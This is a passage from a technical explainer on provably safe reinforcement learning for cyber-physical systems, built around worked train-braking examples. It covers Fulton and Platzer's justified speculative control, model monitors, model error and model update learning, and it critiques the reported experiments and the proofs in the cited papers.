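After training, an operator may want to copy only the learned policy into a machine. Fulton and Platzer say in the 2018 paper that the theorem extends to such an extracted policy if there is a fallback policy known to be safe. *Safe AI for CPS*, their invited paper of the same year, omits this condition and claims that the theorem implies the safety of extracted policies, which is false without the fallback.

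In Q-learning, for example, suppose the learner loses one point for each second of travel and every table entry starts at zero. With 26 metres left at 14 metres per second, the filter has always blocked acceleration, so the entry for accelerating is still zero. The entry for braking is negative, because the learner has tried braking and lost points for the time it took. Without the filter, a policy that picks the highest entry accelerates, and the train passes $e$. The learner did not learn during training that accelerating there was dangerous, because the filter kept it from ever seeing the result.

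The operator can preserve the guarantee by keeping the controller monitor and replacing each rejected action with braking. The induction then applies unchanged to a learner that no longer updates. Engineers have long used a similar arrangement called Simplex, in which a monitor switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that ModelPlex differs by deriving its monitors, with a proof of correctness, from a verified model and by also checking whether the physical behaviour fits the model.

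### Matters outside the theorem

The theorem does not guarantee progress or reward. The many cruise-control runs in which the follower lost track of its leader all satisfied the theorem. An operator who needs the train to arrive must prove arrival separately or test for it.

The guarantee also covers only the safety condition that someone wrote down. The train's condition, $x \le e$, does not cover passengers who fall when the train brakes hard, the speed limit on a curve or another train behind. The cruise-control condition rules out the follower hitting its leader, but not a third car hitting the follower. A proof can also succeed for a formula that does not express what its author meant, and some of the printed examples have this flaw.

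Fulton and Platzer assume that the learner can observe the entire state directly. A real sensor can be wrong or late. Suppose the computer reads a distance of 26 metres to $e$ and a speed of 14 metres per second, and correctly commands braking, but the brakes engage 0.2 seconds late. During the delay the train keeps accelerating, covers 2.84 metres and reaches 14.4 metres per second. It now needs 25.92 metres to stop but has only 23.16, so it passes $e$ by about 2.8 metres. Neither the proof nor the monitor contains an error, but the cycle lasted longer than the model's $T$. An engineer has to include such delays in $T$ or elsewhere in the model.

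The guarantee also assumes that the software running the filter implements it correctly. For their 2019 simulations, Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors from ModelPlex's C output into Python by hand and discretized the continuous quantities. They call the result a research prototype and note that a verified compilation process like VeriPhy would remove the uncertainty these steps introduce.

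### Averages, probabilities and limited horizons

Many other safe reinforcement learning methods offer weaker guarantees in exchange for weaker assumptions. Some limit the *expected* harm from accidents. If the limit is one collision per 1,000 trips, a railway that runs 100 trips a day can have a collision every ten days and still meet it. Fulton and Platzer compare their method with two others that don't rule out individual crashes. Constrained policy optimization guarantees that a learner nearly satisfies its constraints during training. In trust region policy optimization, "safety" means only that the policy keeps improving.

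A guarantee with *high probability* limits how often the bad event may occur, and its strength depends on the period it covers. If each trip independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that 1,000 trips are all safe is only about 37 per cent. Limiting the probability of any failure across all 1,000 trips to 0.1 per cent is a far stronger guarantee. The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues limit the total probability of failure in this second way.

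JSC's theorem contains no probability, but its guarantee is still uncertain in practice because it depends on an accurate model, and nobody has assigned a probability to the model being accurate. Statistical evidence from a real track can reflect worn brakes if they occurred during the tests, but a proof does not cover them if its model assumes different brakes. Proof is more useful than testing when dangerous events are too rare to test, and when the physical assumptions are simple enough to check. Fulton and Platzer stress that the assumptions can be checked, since engineers can read the differential equations and see what the guarantee depends on.

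Guarantees over a *bounded horizon* cover only a fixed time ahead. A train with 26 metres left at 14 metres per second can accelerate for a second without passing $e$, so a check that covers only the next second would allow this, even though the train could then no longer stop before $e$. A longer horizon reduces this problem, but the loop invariant solves it by ensuring that every safe cycle ends in a state from which another safe cycle is possible. Mitsch cites finite-time analysis as one example of how current tools that verify a neural network together with its environment are limited in generality.

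The temporal-logic shields of Alshiekh and colleagues also give guarantees that are neither time-limited nor probabilistic, but for a discrete abstraction of the machine. The accuracy assumption applies to that abstraction, and coarse cells make the filter more cautious. If the designer divides the track into 10-metre cells, the shield cannot distinguish a remaining distance of 26 metres from one of 20. A train travelling at 14 metres per second needs 24.5 metres to stop, so 26 metres is enough, but the shield would have to treat the state as unsafe because 20 metres is not. It would also have forbidden the acceleration that led to that state. Fulton and Platzer consider such methods limited for physical systems, but grant that they express many constraints on discrete planning problems concisely.

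Some tools verify models that contain differential equations without using dL, for example by model checking hybrid automata, which are state machines with continuous motion in each state. Fulton and Platzer accept that these tools can show that a model is safe. They prefer dL because ModelPlex also provides monitors with their own proofs, and JSC needs both the model's safety proof and the proven monitors.

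### Verifying the trained network

An engineer could try to prove that a trained neural network never chooses an unsafe action, instead of filtering its actions. Fulton and Platzer consider this suitable when mistakes during training do no harm, as in a simulator. It cannot protect a machine while it learns on a real track, because the proof comes after training. If the proof fails, the engineer may have to retrain the network from scratch.

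Mitsch argues that checking a network in isolation cannot give the required guarantee, since safety depends on how the network interacts with its environment. A limit on the network's output acceleration, for instance, means little without the train's speed and distance. However, a dL proof can supply the missing connection. If $\pi$ is the trained policy and CM the controller monitor, the engineer has to prove

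$$\text{Inv}(s) \rightarrow \text{CM}(\pi(s), s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

This formula describes a single decision of the network. It needs no loop or differential equation because the monitor and the invariant already account for the motion. If the formula is true, the filter never intervenes, and the induction proves that the network stays safe indefinitely without it. Like the filter's guarantee, this proof assumes that the model is accurate. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies dL to neural controllers.

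Proving the formula is much harder than evaluating a monitor. The filter checks one action in one state, while the proof must cover every state that satisfies the invariant, including states the train may never reach. A work cited in the 2024 paper shows that even for the simplest neural networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given range produces an output in a given range. This means no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently.

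The proof also requires the network to choose a safe action in every state the proof covers. Suppose the train is travelling at 14 metres per second and needs 47 metres to accelerate safely. If the network still accelerates with 46.9 metres left, the formula is false, and the engineer must retrain or repair the network. With a filter, the train would brake and continue. A verified network can run without a filter or fallback, which may matter on a small computer, but each later update to the network requires a new proof.

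## What happens when the expert model is wrong

The safety guarantee requires an accurate model, but Fulton and Platzer concede in their 2018 paper that even the best models are incomplete. Detailed physical models are expensive to develop and often too complex to verify, so experts simplify them. Whether a bad simplification causes an accident depends on how early the monitors detect it and on what the filter does next.

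### Kinds of model error

| Error | Example | What the model monitor detects |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | the model assumes braking at 4 m/s², but the brakes achieve 3 | a mismatch, once the train brakes |
| Missing disturbance | the wheels sometimes slip on wet rails | a mismatch in the cycles in which they slip |
| Missing object or behaviour | another train is standing on the track before $e$ | nothing, if the model has no variable for it |
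| Too much caution | the model allows for braking as weak as 3 m/s², but the brakes always achieve 4 | nothing |

When a parameter is wrong, the equations have the right form but contain a wrong number. The error shows only when that number affects the motion, so a train can accelerate and coast for hours without producing any evidence about its brakes.

An expert can account for a disturbance by adding a bounded term to the equations. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer do this for a car, whose speed changes at the rate $a + d$ instead of $a$, where $d$ can take any value between two limits. If the train has $A = 2$, $B = 4$ and $T = 1$, and $d$ can be as large as 1, the filter has to allow for acceleration of 3 and braking of only 3. Accelerating from 10 metres per second then requires 39.7 metres of free track instead of 29. The proof applies only when the disturbance stays within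 its limits.

An object missing from the model is harder to detect, because the model monitor compares only the variables in the model. If another train is standing 50 metres before $e$, the first train's position and speed follow the equations until the collision. Both monitors pass, and the safety condition $x \le e$ is still true at impact.

A model can also include an object but leave out something it does. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The initial specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both requirements, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

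An overcautious model causes no accidents. It can even count as accurate, since the definition lets the physical part include outcomes that never occur. But if it allows for braking as weak as 3 m/s², the filter requires 35 metres for an acceleration that needs only 29. The learner never tries the forbidden acceleration, so it collects no evidence that the limit is too strict. If the model instead fixes the braking rate at exactly 3 m/s², justified speculative control (JSC) lifts the filter when the brakes work better than expected. A train that brakes from 12 m/s slows to 8 m/s after one second, but the model predicts 9 m/s, so the model monitor rejects the result.

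### Brakes that are too weak

Suppose the model assumes the train can brake at 4 metres per second squared, but it can only brake at 3. The train is travelling at 10 metres per second with 29 metres left, just enough for the filter to let it accelerate.

| Time | Distance left | Speed | Stopping distance in the model | Real stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 29 m | 10 m/s | 12.5 m | 16.7 m |
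| 1 s, after accelerating | 18 m | 12 m/s | 18 m | 24 m |
| 2 s, after braking | 7.5 m | 9 m/s | 10.1 m | 13.5 m |

After the first second, the filter permits only braking, but the train can no longer stop in time. It passes $e$ at 6 metres per second.

The model monitor accepts the first cycle because the model predicts acceleration correctly. The error appears only after the first braking cycle, when the train is travelling at 9 metres per second instead of the predicted 8. By then it has 7.5 metres of track left and needs 13.5 to stop. No check of the train's motion could have given an earlier warning, because the train had not yet braked. If it had braked once with plenty of track ahead, the monitor would have detected the error while there was still room to stop.

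*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves that a fallback action can preserve the invariant despite a physical violation, but only if it takes over in the last state before the violation and the motion that follows fits the model. The train meets neither condition. In its last state before the violation, with 18 metres left, the computer has no sign of trouble, so it would not switch to the fallback. The fallback would also be braking, and the model is wrong about the effect of braking.

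### A lost invariant

In a second example, the brakes achieve the full 4 metres per second squared, but a brief slide on wet rails leaves the train moving at 10 metres per second with 12 metres left. It needs 12.5 metres to stop. The model monitor rejects the slide, so JSC lifts the filter for the learner's next action. Even if the learner brakes fully from that point, the train overruns by half a metre.

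One second later the train has 4 metres left and is travelling at 6 metres per second, as the model predicts. After another second it reaches $e$ at 2 metres per second, also as predicted, and it stops half a metre past $e$. From the slide onwards, the model monitor accepts every change of state and the controller monitor accepts every decision to brake.

Both monitors work correctly here. The safety proof shows that a permitted cycle preserves the invariant, so it doesn't cover a cycle that starts with the invariant false. Mitsch and Platzer's theorems likewise assume that the invariant was true in the earlier state. A single mismatch can make it false, and later cycles that fit the model do not make it true again. JSC compares only the latest two states, so it resumes normal filtering after the slide even though the guarantee no longer applies.

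Testing the invariant before each action would reveal the problem, because 12 metres is less than 12.5. Fulton and Platzer's controller monitor in *Safe AI for CPS* includes such a test in its braking branch, although the program printed beside it has none in that branch. The monitor would permit no action for the train in this example, so someone would still have to specify what the train should do.

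Small errors can also add up without triggering the monitor. Suppose the brakes achieve 3.9 metres per second squared and the monitor tolerates errors of 0.2 in speed and distance. After each full second of braking, the train is 0.1 metres per second faster than the model predicts. This is within the tolerance, and the next comparison starts from the train's actual speed. A train that begins braking at 12 metres per second with 18 metres left overruns by almost half a metre.

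Mitsch and Platzer demonstrate gradual drift with an aircraft that measures another aircraft's speed to within 0.1 units, where the model assumes that speed is constant. Two correct readings can differ by 0.2, so a monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one would accept the sequence 0.5, 0.65, 0.8, even though no constant speed fits all three. Their improved monitor keeps a range of possible true speeds. After the first two readings, the speed must lie between 0.55 and 0.6. The third reading would require at least 0.7, so the monitor raises an alarm. The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues go further by using run-time estimates to set the filter's limits.

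### Lifting the filter or falling back

Fulton and Platzer argue that JSC should lift the filter after a mismatch because the model that justified it evidently does not describe the machine. The permitted actions are proved safe only if the model's equations hold, so outside the model they may be no safer than the others. Letting the learner choose any action also gives it a chance to return to states that the model describes. In *Safe AI for CPS*, they call this a best-effort attempt and say that the guarantee is lost unless the deviations from the model have known limits.

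Lifting the filter can help if the controller part of the model leaves out a useful action. Suppose the train has an emergency brake that decelerates it at 6 metres per second squared, and the expert omitted it because it damages the wheels. In the weak-brake example, the train is moving at 9 metres per second with 7.5 metres left when the model monitor first fails. The emergency brake would stop it in 6.75 metres, but the filter would block that action if left on.

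However, a learner that has never used the emergency brake has no particular reason to choose it when the monitor fails. A designer who knows about the brake can make it the fallback action for that case, as in the Simplex arrangement.

Lifting the filter can also turn a harmless mismatch into an accident. Suppose the train with weak brakes is travelling at 12 metres per second with 30.5 metres left, and brakes for one second. It then has 20 metres left at 9 metres per second, and the model monitor's check fails. Further braking would stop the train in 13.5 metres, which is 6.5 metres before $e$. The old filter would still forbid acceleration, despite its wrong braking rate, because its test requires 25.1 metres. With JSC, a learner rewarded for speed may accelerate, which leaves the train 10 metres from $e$ at 11 metres per second. The acceleration fits the model, so the filter comes back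 on and permits only braking, and the train passes $e$ at 7.8 metres per second.

The choice between braking and accelerating still matters when the train cannot avoid passing $e$. A train that is 7.5 metres from $e$, moving at 9 metres per second with only the weak brakes, passes $e$ at 6 metres per second if it brakes. If it accelerates, it passes $e$ at 10.5 metres per second, with about three times the kinetic energy.

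If a machine can stop safely, switching to a fallback action chosen in advance is a better default than lifting the filter. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a train that stops in a burning tunnel may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. The fallback may also depend on the same incorrect value as the rest of the model, so it should rely on as few of the model's assumptions as possible. Lifting the filter is easier to justify when nobody can name a good action in advance, or when mistakes do little harm, as in a simulator.

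Georgescu and colleagues respond to a mismatch by pausing the learner and repairing the specification. Their software first weakens the assumptions until they allow what happened. It then checks whether a shield can still meet the requirements, and weakens those too if it cannot. When water and methane rise together in the mine, the software has to weaken one of the pump's two requirements. The repaired formulas are readable, so an engineer can see what the shield no longer guarantees. But a moving train cannot pause while software looks for a new specification, so it would need a fallback.

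Other methods learn the model from experience instead of relying on an expert. In most environments tested in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield with a learned model led to about as many safety violations as one with the true model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that shields built from a single estimate of each probability can violate safety. Its method learns a model that allows for uncertainty in the probabilities, and the resulting shield guarantees safety with high confidence during and after learning.

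### Rewarding a return to the model

In the basic version of JSC, the learner keeps maximising the same reward, so it has no special reason to return to modelled states. Fulton and Platzer also test a variant, JSCQ, in which the learner instead minimises a measure of how far the machine is from what the model describes while the filter is off.

Their two papers describe this measure differently. The original paper uses the distance between the current state and the modelled environment, while *Safe AI for CPS* describes a reward for reducing the difference between the model's predictions and the sensor readings. This matters for the train with weak brakes. Each second of braking produces an error of 1 metre per second because the model is wrong about the brakes, but accelerating produces no error because the model is right about the motor. A learner that minimises prediction error would therefore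 accelerate towards $e$.

A measure of how badly the state violates the invariant would favour braking in this case because it would reward the learner for gaining room to stop, although it would still depend on the model's braking rate. With any measure, the learner needs time to find out which actions improve it, and a train with 7.5 metres left has less than a second.

### The experiments with injected errors

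Fulton and Platzer tested JSC with a wrong model in the same cruise-control simulation. The simulator had a 5 per cent chance of shifting the relative position of the cars by −2 units, which the model does not allow. They then ran each learned policy from the same initial states.

| Training steps | Learner | Crash | Fall behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | with JSC | 3 | 12,539 | 306 |
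| 1,000 | Q-learning alone | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
| 10,000 | with JSC | 7 | 12,502 | 339 |
| 10,000 | Q-learning alone | 10,546 | 2,215 | 87 |
| 100,000 | with JSC | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 100,000 | Q-learning alone | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

JSC had no crashes without the shifts and between three and seven with them. Fulton and Platzer attribute all the crashes to the injected faults and conclude that JSC can control the car reasonably well despite small errors in the model. The table supports that conclusion for one kind of error. But more than 96 per cent of the JSC runs ended with the follower losing track of its leader, and a shift of two units hardly matters at a large distance. A policy that followed closely, as a useful cruise control should, would have less room to absorb the shifts.

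A further experiment compared JSC with JSCQ at higher error rates, again by counting the initial states that led to a crash:

| Perturbation | JSC | JSCQ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

Fulton and Platzer write that JSCQ begins to outperform JSC as the perturbation increases. The crash counts are too small to establish this, and each is a single count with no repeated training runs or measure of spread. In the previous experiment, JSC's count at 5 per cent varied between 3 and 7 with the amount of training, which is more than the two methods differ at 5 or 25 per cent. Even if the crashes were independent, the difference between counts of 41 and 34 would have a standard deviation of about 8.7, which is larger than the difference itself. The real uncertainty is probably larger still, because all the runs for one method use the same learned policy, and one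 bad table entry can cause crashes from many initial states.

All three comparisons favour JSCQ, but that could be chance, since three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time. To tell whether JSCQ is better, the experiment would have to train both methods many times from different random starting points. For comparison, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* repeated each run 100 times. *Safe AI for CPS* also reports that the new reward drove the learner back to safe states quickly, but the published table counts crashes, not the time taken to return.

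Neither experiment tests whether lifting the filter after a mismatch was better than the alternatives. To test this, Fulton and Platzer would have needed a version that keeps the filter on after a mismatch, or one that always increases the gap, an action their model permits in every state. If the percentages give the chance of a shift in each cycle, JSC had its filter off about half the time at the highest error rate. Some of the 41 crashes may have resulted from unfiltered actions that a fallback would have prevented, and others may have been unavoidable after the shift.

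### A simulator that contradicts its specification

The materials for a challenge at the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods show how hard it can be to tell which description is wrong. The organisers provided a written specification of a self-driving car on a highway, a simulator called highway-env and trained neural-network controllers. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) wrote a dL model from the specification and proved that the car never collides with another car in its lane. Their proof allows braking strength to vary between two limits and reaction time to vary up to a maximum.

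The model differs from the simulator in several ways. In the specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car. In the simulator's supplied configuration, it lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller then adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15 and the car accelerates. A filter that falls back on "brake" would then speed the car up.

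The simulator also always gives the car full braking power, although the specification allows for weaker brakes. Its traffic model rarely makes the cars in front brake hard. A network trained in this simulator gets little experience of situations in which it has to keep its distance.

Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct braking and acceleration and trained a new network, so their results do not describe the supplied controllers. They used the program NCubeV to search for all states in which the invariant is true but the network chooses an action that the controller monitor rejects. In 3.6 hours it found 14,917 regions of such states. In ordinary traffic, simulations that started from examples in these regions produced 538 crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the front car made an emergency stop, the simulations produced 3,593 crashes.

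A separate test ran the network 1,000 times from random states inside the invariant, with weaker brakes and a front car that made an emergency stop. The network crashed in 99.6 per cent of the runs. With a JSC filter, or with a monitor that replaced unsafe actions, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47. The filter's model included weak brakes and emergency stops, so the filter protected the car in situations that the simulator had not prepared the network for.

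To get this result, Prebet and colleagues had to change JSC. In early tests, the simulated motion differed so much from the dL equations that the ordinary model monitor would have switched the filter off in most of the state space. They replaced the monitor with a check that the current state satisfies the invariant, and they had to relax the check's speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the specified range. For the train with weak brakes at 9 metres per second and 20 metres from $e$, this version would keep the filter on, since the model's stopping distance is only 10.1 metres, and the train would stop in time. The new check does not test whether the motion fits the equations, so it loses the early warning that a model monitor can provide. Still, their decision is practical evidence against lifting the filter at every mismatch.

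They also trained a second, smaller network under harder conditions. Front cars had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round, and at least 80 per cent of the runs started inside the invariant. The new network did not crash in 1,000 test runs with emergency stops. NCubeV still found 11,059 regions of unsafe decisions, and simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. Random test runs seldom start in the unsafe states that NCubeV searches for. The crash totals do not show that the second network was worse than the first, because the two searches covered different traffic situations and numbers of cars.

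In 181 of the ordinary-traffic cases and 40 of the emergency-stop cases, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could, which seemed to contradict the proof. Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the simulator's arithmetic, which approximates continuous motion in small steps. For example, a train that brakes at 4 metres per second squared from 12 metres per second travels 10 metres in the first second. A simulator that updates ten times a second and uses the speed at the start of each step calculates 10.2 metres. With smaller steps, the false crashes disappeared, while almost all of the crashes caused by the network's decisions remained.

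Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. Their evidence is strong for the supplied configuration, since the written specification defines what "brake" should mean and how weak the brakes can be. They acknowledge that they assumed throughout that their model was right and the simulator was wrong, and that in other projects the model could be wrong. Without a specification, they would have had to decide whether to change the simulator's actions or write a different dL model.

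## Keeping several candidate models

When observations contradict a filter's only model, the filter has no basis for deciding which actions are safe. Fulton and Platzer (2019) therefore start with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. Their method, *model update learning*, permits an action only if the controller monitors of all remaining candidates accept it. After each control cycle, it discards every candidate whose model monitor rejects the observed change of state, so the filter becomes less restrictive as candidates are eliminated.

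### Two possible braking rates

Suppose an engineer knows that a train's brakes achieve either 3 or 4 metres per second squared, but not which. "Brake" then has to be a command that both candidates share, and the physical part of each candidate turns the command into its own deceleration. If the rate were part of the action, as in $a := -B$, each candidate would reject the other's braking. With $A = 2$, $T = 1$ and a speed of 10 metres per second, the candidates compare as follows:

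| | Braking at 3 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Free track needed to accelerate | 35 m | 29 m |
| Prediction after accelerating for 1 s | 11 m covered, 12 m/s | 11 m covered, 12 m/s |
| Prediction after braking for 1 s | 8.5 m covered, 7 m/s | 8 m covered, 6 m/s |

While both candidates remain, the train needs 35 metres to accelerate. With 32 metres left it must brake, which also tests the brakes. If its measured speed after one second is 6 metres per second, the candidate with weaker brakes is ruled out, and from then on the train needs only 29 metres to accelerate when travelling at 10 metres per second. If the measured speed is 7, the candidate with stronger brakes is ruled out and the limit stays at 35. Accelerating would not have distinguished the candidates, because both predict the same result for it.

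In the previous section, a filter that assumed the stronger brakes let a train with weak brakes accelerate from a point 29 metres before $e$, and the train overran $e$. With both candidates in the set, the train would brake at once and stop after 16.7 metres.

An acceleration that is safe with weak brakes is also safe with strong ones, so the candidate with weaker brakes always sets the limit for the train. Other candidates may conflict. At an intersection, one model of another driver might permit a car only to brake while a second permits it only to drive on, so no action would pass both monitors. Fulton and Platzer rule this out by assuming that every state has at least one action that all remaining candidates permit. The train meets this assumption because both of its candidates always permit braking.

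### The safety theorem

According to the theorem, the system is safe at every step if the initial set contains an accurate model, even if nobody knows which one it is. The other candidates can be wrong in any way, because including them can only rule out actions that the accurate model would permit.

Let $m^*$ be the accurate candidate and $\text{Inv}^*$ its loop invariant. The proof shows by induction that before every cycle, $m^*$ is still in the set and the state satisfies $\text{Inv}^*$. Both are true at the start if the first state satisfies the initial condition of $m^*$. While $m^*$ is in the set, every chosen action has passed the controller monitor of $m^*$, so the proof for a single accurate model applies to the cycle and shows that the next state is safe and satisfies $\text{Inv}^*$.

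The only new step is to show that $m^*$ stays in the set. An accurate model permits the observed change of state, so its model monitor, if complete, accepts the change. The theorem for justified speculative control (JSC) needs the same assumption.

The proof in the extended version of Fulton and Platzer's paper carries only the safety condition from one cycle to the next. That is too weak for an induction, since a train that still satisfies it may already be unable to stop in time. Their definitions also do not require the first state to satisfy the initial condition of $m^*$. Since the engineer does not know which candidate is accurate, the first state should satisfy the initial conditions of all of them. For example, a train at 10 metres per second with 14 metres left could stop with the stronger brakes, which need 12.5 metres, but not with the weaker ones.

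The formal definition also has an indexing slip. It tests each action against the state one cycle earlier, so it could allow a train to accelerate because the train had enough room then, even if it no longer does. The printed algorithm tests the current state, and implementers should follow it on this point.

### When no candidate is left

Suppose the brakes actually achieve 3.5 metres per second squared, and the train is travelling at 10 metres per second with 20 metres left. The filter permits only braking. One second later the train has 11.75 metres left and is moving at 6.5 metres per second, but the candidates predicted 7 and 6. Both model monitors reject the change, so the set of candidates is empty.

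The algorithm computes the permitted actions as

$$\{a \in \mathcal{A} \;:\; \text{for all } m \in M,\ \text{the controller monitor of } m \text{ accepts } a\},$$

where $M$ is the set of remaining candidates. If $M$ is empty, the condition is true of every action, so the learner may do anything. It could accelerate for a second, which would leave the train 4.25 metres from $e$ at 8.5 metres per second, and the train would then pass $e$ by about 6 metres even under full braking. The weaker candidate would have prevented this, because its test requires 19.5 metres.

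This does not contradict the theorem, since neither candidate was accurate, but it is still a poor default. JSC restores its filter as soon as a change of state fits the model again, whereas in model update learning nothing adds candidates back during a run, so the filter stays off. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer suggest that once the set is empty, a last resort is to look for any model that might lead to reasonable behaviour, even one without a proof. The algorithm printed there also lacks a case for the empty set. An implementer can add one, such as full braking.

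The engineer can also make an empty set less likely by giving each candidate a range of values. One candidate could cover braking rates from 3 to 3.5 and another rates from 3.5 to 4. The first would require 35 metres and the second 31.6 metres. Brakes with any constant rate between 3 and 4 would then fit at least one candidate.

A drawback of ranges is that observations can't rule out a model for being overcautious. A candidate that allows every braking rate from 3 to 4 stays in the set even if the brakes always achieve exactly 4.

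### Experiments that remove candidates

A learner that brakes only when it has to may take a long time to learn how well its brakes work. Fulton and Platzer therefore add an active version of the algorithm, in which each candidate also predicts the next state for a given action and duration. The algorithm looks for an action on which these predictions differ. An *elimination rate* between 0 and 1 determines how often the algorithm requires such an experiment instead of letting the learner pursue its reward. The algorithm chooses experiments only from the actions that all candidates permit, so the safety theorem still applies.

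Open track is a good place for the train to experiment. With the stronger brakes, braking for one second and then accelerating back to 10 metres per second takes three seconds in total and leaves the train 6 metres behind one that kept a steady speed, but from then on it is allowed to accelerate with 6 metres less track ahead.

The convergence theorem assumes that there are finitely many actions and that every state offers, for each wrong candidate, an action that all candidates permit and that would expose the wrong one. The probability that a wrong candidate is still in the set then approaches zero as the number of steps grows. If each step removes one of $k$ wrong candidates with probability $q$, independently of the others, the probability that at least one remains after $n$ steps is

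$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j}\, q^{j} (1-q)^{n-j}.$$

With two wrong candidates, $q = 0.1$ and 50 steps, this is about 3.4 per cent. The formula in the printed proof would give 0.6 per cent because it omits the factor $\binom{n}{j}$, which counts the ways to spread $j$ removals over $n$ steps. The limit is zero with or without this factor.

Few machines meet the condition in every state. For example, a stationary train cannot test its brakes, because both candidate models predict that it will stay where it is. The same conclusion follows from a weaker condition, which is that opportunities to rule out the remaining wrong candidates keep recurring. A train that regularly drives on open track meets this weaker condition.

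Some opportunities come only once. Fulton and Platzer give an example in a footnote, shown here with added parentheses:

$$x \ge 0 \wedge t = 0 \rightarrow [\big(((?t = 0;\ x := 1) \cup x := 0);\ \{x' = F,\ t' = 1\}\big)^*]\; x \ge 0.$$

The three candidates set $F$ to 0, 5 or $x$. The action $x := 1$ is available only at time zero, and it separates all three, because $x$ then stays at 1, grows steadily or grows exponentially. The action $x := 0$ separates only $F = 5$ from the other two, because $x$ then stays at 0 under both $F = 0$ and $F = x$. If $F$ is really 0 and the learner begins with $x := 0$, it rules out $F = 5$ but loses its only chance to rule out $F = x$.

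The mistake does no harm here because all three candidates permit the same actions. If the surviving candidate had a stricter controller part, it would restrict the learner for the rest of the run. An algorithm that only looks for an experiment that removes a candidate immediately can miss one that would remove more.

### Changing a model together with its proof

The safety theorem is useful only if the engineer can produce a set that contains an accurate model. Writing and proving each candidate separately would be slow, so Fulton and Platzer propose *verification-preserving model updates*. Each update takes a dL formula and its KeYmaera X proof script, and returns a new formula with a new proof script. The formula's physical part is an assumption about the world, so data can give reasons to change it. The controller part follows from the physical part and the safety condition, so the update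 can derive it.

*Parameter values.* The simplest update replaces a symbol such as $B$ with a measured number in both the model and the proof. The train's proof holds for every positive $B$, so substituting 3 and 4 gives the two candidates above without a new proof. A more automatic version detects which variables are parameters and uses the initial conditions to restrict their values, which would rule out a negative braking rate.

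*Tighter bounds.* A model written for a safety proof often uses the worst case for a quantity that is hard to calculate. This update replaces the worst case with a closer approximation from a series expansion, along with a proof that the approximation errs on the safe side. For example, a train starts coasting at 20 metres per second, and air resistance slows it by a tenth of its speed per second. Ignoring air resistance gives a bound of 20 metres on the distance travelled in the first second. The first three terms of the series give 19.03 metres, still slightly more than the true distance.

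*Disturbances.* Another update adds a bounded disturbance to the differential equations and enlarges the safety margins in the controller's tests, as in the earlier train example.

*Moving obstacles.* A robot may not know whether an object will stay where it is. One update turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and the new controller keeps the robot away from the entire circle. The printed equations for the obstacle, $x' = -y$ and $y' = -x$, describe a hyperbola because of a sign error, and the second should be $y' = x$. With the printed equations, an obstacle that starts at (1, 0), one metre from the centre, would be about 14 metres from it after three seconds. A KeYmaera X proof that assumes circular motion would fail with these equations, which would reveal the mistake.

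The most ambitious update needs no initial model, only recorded data and a safety condition. Fulton and Platzer describe an exhaustive search for differential equations that fit the data. The update then uses the solutions of these equations to compute a controller and a proof that it is safe. This works only for linear equations whose solutions stay within decidable arithmetic. The proof also assumes that the learned equations are correct, which it cannot establish.

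Updates also make the theorem's main assumption easier to meet. As Fulton and Platzer explain in *Safe AI for CPS*, an engineer can apply every available update to every model for a fixed number of rounds before the machine starts. The assumption then holds if some sequence of these updates leads from an initial model to an accurate one. The set can grow quickly, as five updates can turn one model into 156 over three rounds. Each added model may also forbid more actions, so a large set can leave the learner with few permitted actions until experiments rule out some of the models.

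### The 2019 experiments

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on cruise control in which the relative acceleration of the two cars was the controller's chosen value multiplied by an unknown factor $p$. The factor stayed constant during an episode but could change between episodes. Updates produced candidates with different values of $p$, and the learner had to find the right one while driving. Over 1,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps each, model update learning had no crashes, while JSC had 204. Model update learning also collected much more reward.

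The absence of crashes is expected from the theorem, since the set contained the correct model. The comparison with JSC mainly shows the benefit of including that model. JSC had a single model, and a more cautious one that allowed for every possible $p$ might also have avoided the crashes, but with less reward. Testing that version would have shown how much the learner gains by discarding candidates. The simulation used discretised models and hand-translated monitors, so it does not test the complete chain from proof to running code.

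In a second task, a car crosses an intersection with another car in it, then approaches a crosswalk. A pedestrian may walk along the pavement indefinitely or step into the crosswalk at some point between its two edges. The candidate models for the intersection are useless at the crosswalk, so the algorithm restores the full set of models when each new subtask begins. This is safe if every state where a subtask can end is a safe starting state for any subtask that may follow.

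The crosswalk example also shows that some candidate models take longer to rule out than others. A pedestrian stepping onto the road immediately refutes the model in which people stay on the pavement. But a pedestrian who is on the pavement could still cross, so the car has to keep the model in which people cross, and allow for a crossing, until the pedestrian has passed the far edge of the crosswalk. Fulton and Platzer give no crash counts or rewards for this task.

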